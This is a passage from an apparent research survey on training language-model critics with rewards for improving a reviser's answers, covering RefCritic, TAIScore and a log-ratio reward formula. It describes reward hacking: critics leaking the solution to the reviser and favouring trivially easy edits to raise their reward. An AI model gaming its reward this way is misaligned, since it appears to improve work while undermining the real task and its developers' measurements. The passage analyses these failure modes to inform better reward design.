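A critic can also earn a high reward by giving the reviser the answer. Before the imitation stage of *RefCritic*, Tang and colleagues screened out critiques that might leak the solution, but neither of the later rewards penalises a leak. During that later training, the Qwen critic's average output grew from about 500 tokens (words or parts of words) to 3,500, which is long enough to solve the problem and pass on the result. Some of the improvement may therefore come from the critic becoming better at mathematics than the solver. Kim and colleagues instructed their critic not to rewrite the answer, and Li and colleagues allowed theirs only one or two general suggestions. Such instructions help, but a reward for improvement still encourages the critic to give the answer away.

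Critics may also learn to favour easy edits. Suppose one critique asks for a spelling correction, and all five revisions are slightly better. Another asks for a new structure, and three revisions are much better but two are worse. Their utilities are 1.0 and 0.6, so training favours the spelling correction. TAIScore's judge is supposed to consider how important the flaw is, which should help, but rewarding adherence also encourages requests that the current reviser can easily carry out. Modest requests may be best for that reviser, but if the developer later switches to a stronger one, the same critic may ask too little of it.

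Li and colleagues changed their reward to encourage difficult final improvements. If *s*₀ and *s*₁ are the scores before and after revision, on a scale from 0 to 1, the critic earns

*r* = ln[(1 − *s*₀ + 0.1) / (1 − *s*₁ + 0.1)].

An improvement from 0.10 to 0.15 receives a reward of about 0.05, and one from 0.90 to 0.95 receives about 0.29. Replacing this formula with the plain difference in scores lowered the final result by 3.3 points in shopping and 4.3 in science. The formula gives more reward for progress on answers that are already good, but it reflects the difference between an important flaw and a trivial one only if the underlying score does.
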